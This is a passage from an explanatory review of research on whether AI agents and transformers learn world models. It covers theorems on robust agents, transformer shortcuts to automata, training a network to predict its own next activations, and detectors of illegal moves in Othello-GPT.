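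Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if its goals concern only the next state. It has to know which action is best, but not how likely each outcome is. This result is a useful comparison for the legal-move test, which also covers only one step.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

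### Agents that cope with changes to the world

A situation can also be new because the world has changed while the goal has stayed the same. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision from what it observes. Someone changes the world, for example by fixing the value of one variable, and tells the agent about the change but doesn't let it retrain. If the agent still decides optimally after every change of this kind, and every random mixture of them, its decisions almost always reveal which of the variables that influence the outcome cause which others, and with what probabilities.

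For example, suppose a doctor treats patients when infection is more likely than not, and a share *x* of the patients in her ward are infected. She moves to a similar ward where a drug has cured a random share *q* of the infections. She should stop treating when (1 − *q*)*x* falls below 0.5, so if she stops at *q* = 0.375, we can infer that *x* is 0.8. Her decisions after other changes would reveal cause and effect. Infection and fever are correlated whichever causes the other, but the doctor needs to know which causes which to judge patients who have all taken a drug that lowers fever.

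If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. The proof also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the outcome. This assumption fits diagnosis but not driving or chess, where each action changes the state. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

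### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern the information in an agent's behaviour, not how the agent stores it. A huge table of the best action for every history and goal would meet Richens and colleagues' conditions, and every probability could be worked out from it, but like the tic-tac-toe table, it would contain no representation of the state. Richens and colleagues also say that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. The theorems therefore don't establish that a reliable network has a state representation like the one researchers found in Othello-GPT using probes and edits.

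The networks in this debate don't fit the assumptions well either. Othello discs never leave the board and chess pawns never move backwards, so no player can return from a late position to an early one. Manhattan fits better because a taxi can usually drive back to where it was, and the network receives a destination. But reaching a destination is only one kind of goal, and even the random-walk network becomes less reliable on long trips, where the theorem would be most informative. A chatbot accepts almost any goal in words, but nobody could measure its failure rate on every goal of a given length.

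The theorems still give good reason to doubt that a system could be reliable across a very wide range of long tasks without accurate knowledge of its environment. A system that has to handle only a few kinds of new situation might manage with much less knowledge. Inferring reliability from an accurate model is weaker still, because an agent with such a model can fail by planning badly.

### Shortcuts that skip the intermediate states

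A reliable network doesn't have to update the state one step at a time. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied automata, simple machines whose next state depends only on the current state and the next input:

*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here *q* is the state, σ is the input and δ is now the machine's update rule. A lamp with a push switch is an automaton with two states. If 1 means a press and 0 means no press, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 turn the lamp on, leave it on, turn it off and turn it on again. A shortcut is to count the presses. There are three, an odd number, so the lamp is on. A transformer can do this in one layer, because attention can add up all the inputs at once and the small network that follows can classify the total as odd or even.

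Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can find the state of any such machine after *T* inputs with a number of layers that grows only as log *T*. It merges neighbouring groups of inputs, like the models that Li, Guo and Andreas studied. For many machines, a fixed number of layers is enough. For example, a network can locate a walker on a line with a wall at each end by finding the last time the walker was at a wall and adding up the steps since then. In a trained network, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that detect these moments.

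"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" reports training transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of states right on new sequences. So a network can compute the state accurately without going through the earlier states. If it also uses that state to produce its output, it has a world model in the sense used for Othello-GPT.

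However, the shortcut depends on the number of presses, which the original machine doesn't need. In 100 random inputs, that number falls between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time and almost never reaches 80. A network that has learned only from examples which totals are even may get 80 wrong. In Liu and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell when presses were more or less common than in training, and when sequences were longer. Recurrent networks, which update a state at each step, made no errors in either test. Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks may have failed for a similar reason in games longer than any in their training data.

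Liu and colleagues removed the weakness by training transformers to write down each state as they went and to attend mainly to recent tokens. These transformers also got perfect scores on both tests, but they were slower because they had to work through the sequence one step at a time.

### Training a network to predict its own next activations

Teoh and colleagues try to get some of the benefit of step-by-step updating without the extra writing. While the transformer learns to predict the next token, a small second network *g* learns to predict the transformer's next activations from its current ones and the next token:

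*ĥ*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*h*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁)

Here *h* stands for the activations after the last layer. The training error has three parts: the usual next-token error, the distance between the predicted *ĥ*ₜ₊₁ and the real *h*ₜ₊₁, and the difference between the token probabilities they produce. In the taxi task, *g* receives the current activations and the move "north", but not the earlier route. It can predict the next activations only if the current ones contain enough information about where the taxi is. The transformer runs without *g* after training.

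Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, *h*ₜ contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because a network can always use attention to look up earlier tokens. But a vector that stored the whole route would also meet this condition, so two routes to the same intersection could still produce different activations. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method makes a network treat equivalent histories alike.

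Teoh and colleagues tested the method on the random taxi routes. In the detour test, random legal moves replaced 75% of the network's own.

| Training | Valid routes without detours | Compression | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next activations | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

The new objective improved all three scores. But training on several future tokens improved the detour score just as much without improving compression, which measures whether a network treats the same situation consistently. A more consistent map therefore probably doesn't fully explain the greater reliability. Beckmann and colleagues got lower scores from one of the paper's networks in their own tests, so these figures are best compared only with one another.

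A second experiment used rearrangements of five objects, a task that a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't solve at every length. Two-layer transformers trained on sequences of 12 rearrangements failed on sequences of 36, with or without the new objective. But the small network *g*, which had learned from the transformer, got more than 95% right at length 36 when it ran alone, updating its own prediction at each step. It had learned an update rule that worked well beyond the training length.

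The gains in ordinary language are small so far. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, and the models became slightly worse at predicting the next word.

### Warning signs inside the Othello network

If a network can't be made fully reliable, it would help to know when it is about to fail. Cao and colleagues looked for warning signs in Othello-GPT. They estimated a 7.1% chance that a game has included an illegal move by move 58. This chance is cumulative, so it would rise even if every move were equally risky, and the increase isn't evidence that the network gets worse late in a game. When the network played 1,000 games by sampling moves from its own probabilities, 11.5% contained an illegal move. The 7.1% estimate leaves out positions where a player has to pass, which may explain part of the difference.

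Their detector measures how far the activations after the sixth layer shift from one turn to the next. Illegal moves tend to produce smaller shifts than usual for that point in the game. The detector scored 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen legal one.

Cao and colleagues then applied the detector to features from sparse autoencoders, which Davis and colleagues had used for some of their chess edits. In its standard form, a sparse autoencoder turns activations *x* into a longer list of features *f* and rebuilds *x* from them:

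*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*),  *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding *x*, and the second keeps most of the features *f*ᵢ at zero. The autoencoders turned 512 numbers into 8,192 features, of which roughly 200 were active at a time. The best of eight designs raised the score to about 0.75. Cao and colleagues chose that design using the same 500 games they scored it on, so it might do slightly worse on new games.

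Neither score is good enough for an illegal-move alarm. At its best setting, the detector based on raw activations caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. If 11.5% of games contain an illegal move, about one move in 500 is illegal. In 10,000 moves, the detector would catch about 13 of 20 illegal moves and wrongly flag about 3,200 legal ones. It also uses the next few moves to score the current one, so any warning would come late.

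A linear probe trained on labelled examples did much better, scoring 0.94, but labelling them requires knowing the rules. The researchers tested both methods on illegal moves they had inserted into legal games, not on the network's own mistakes. The detector may partly respond to unexpected input, which is different from detecting that the network has lost track of the board.

Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about the detector. The short steps may be only a side effect of an illegal move, in which case changing them would not prevent the move.
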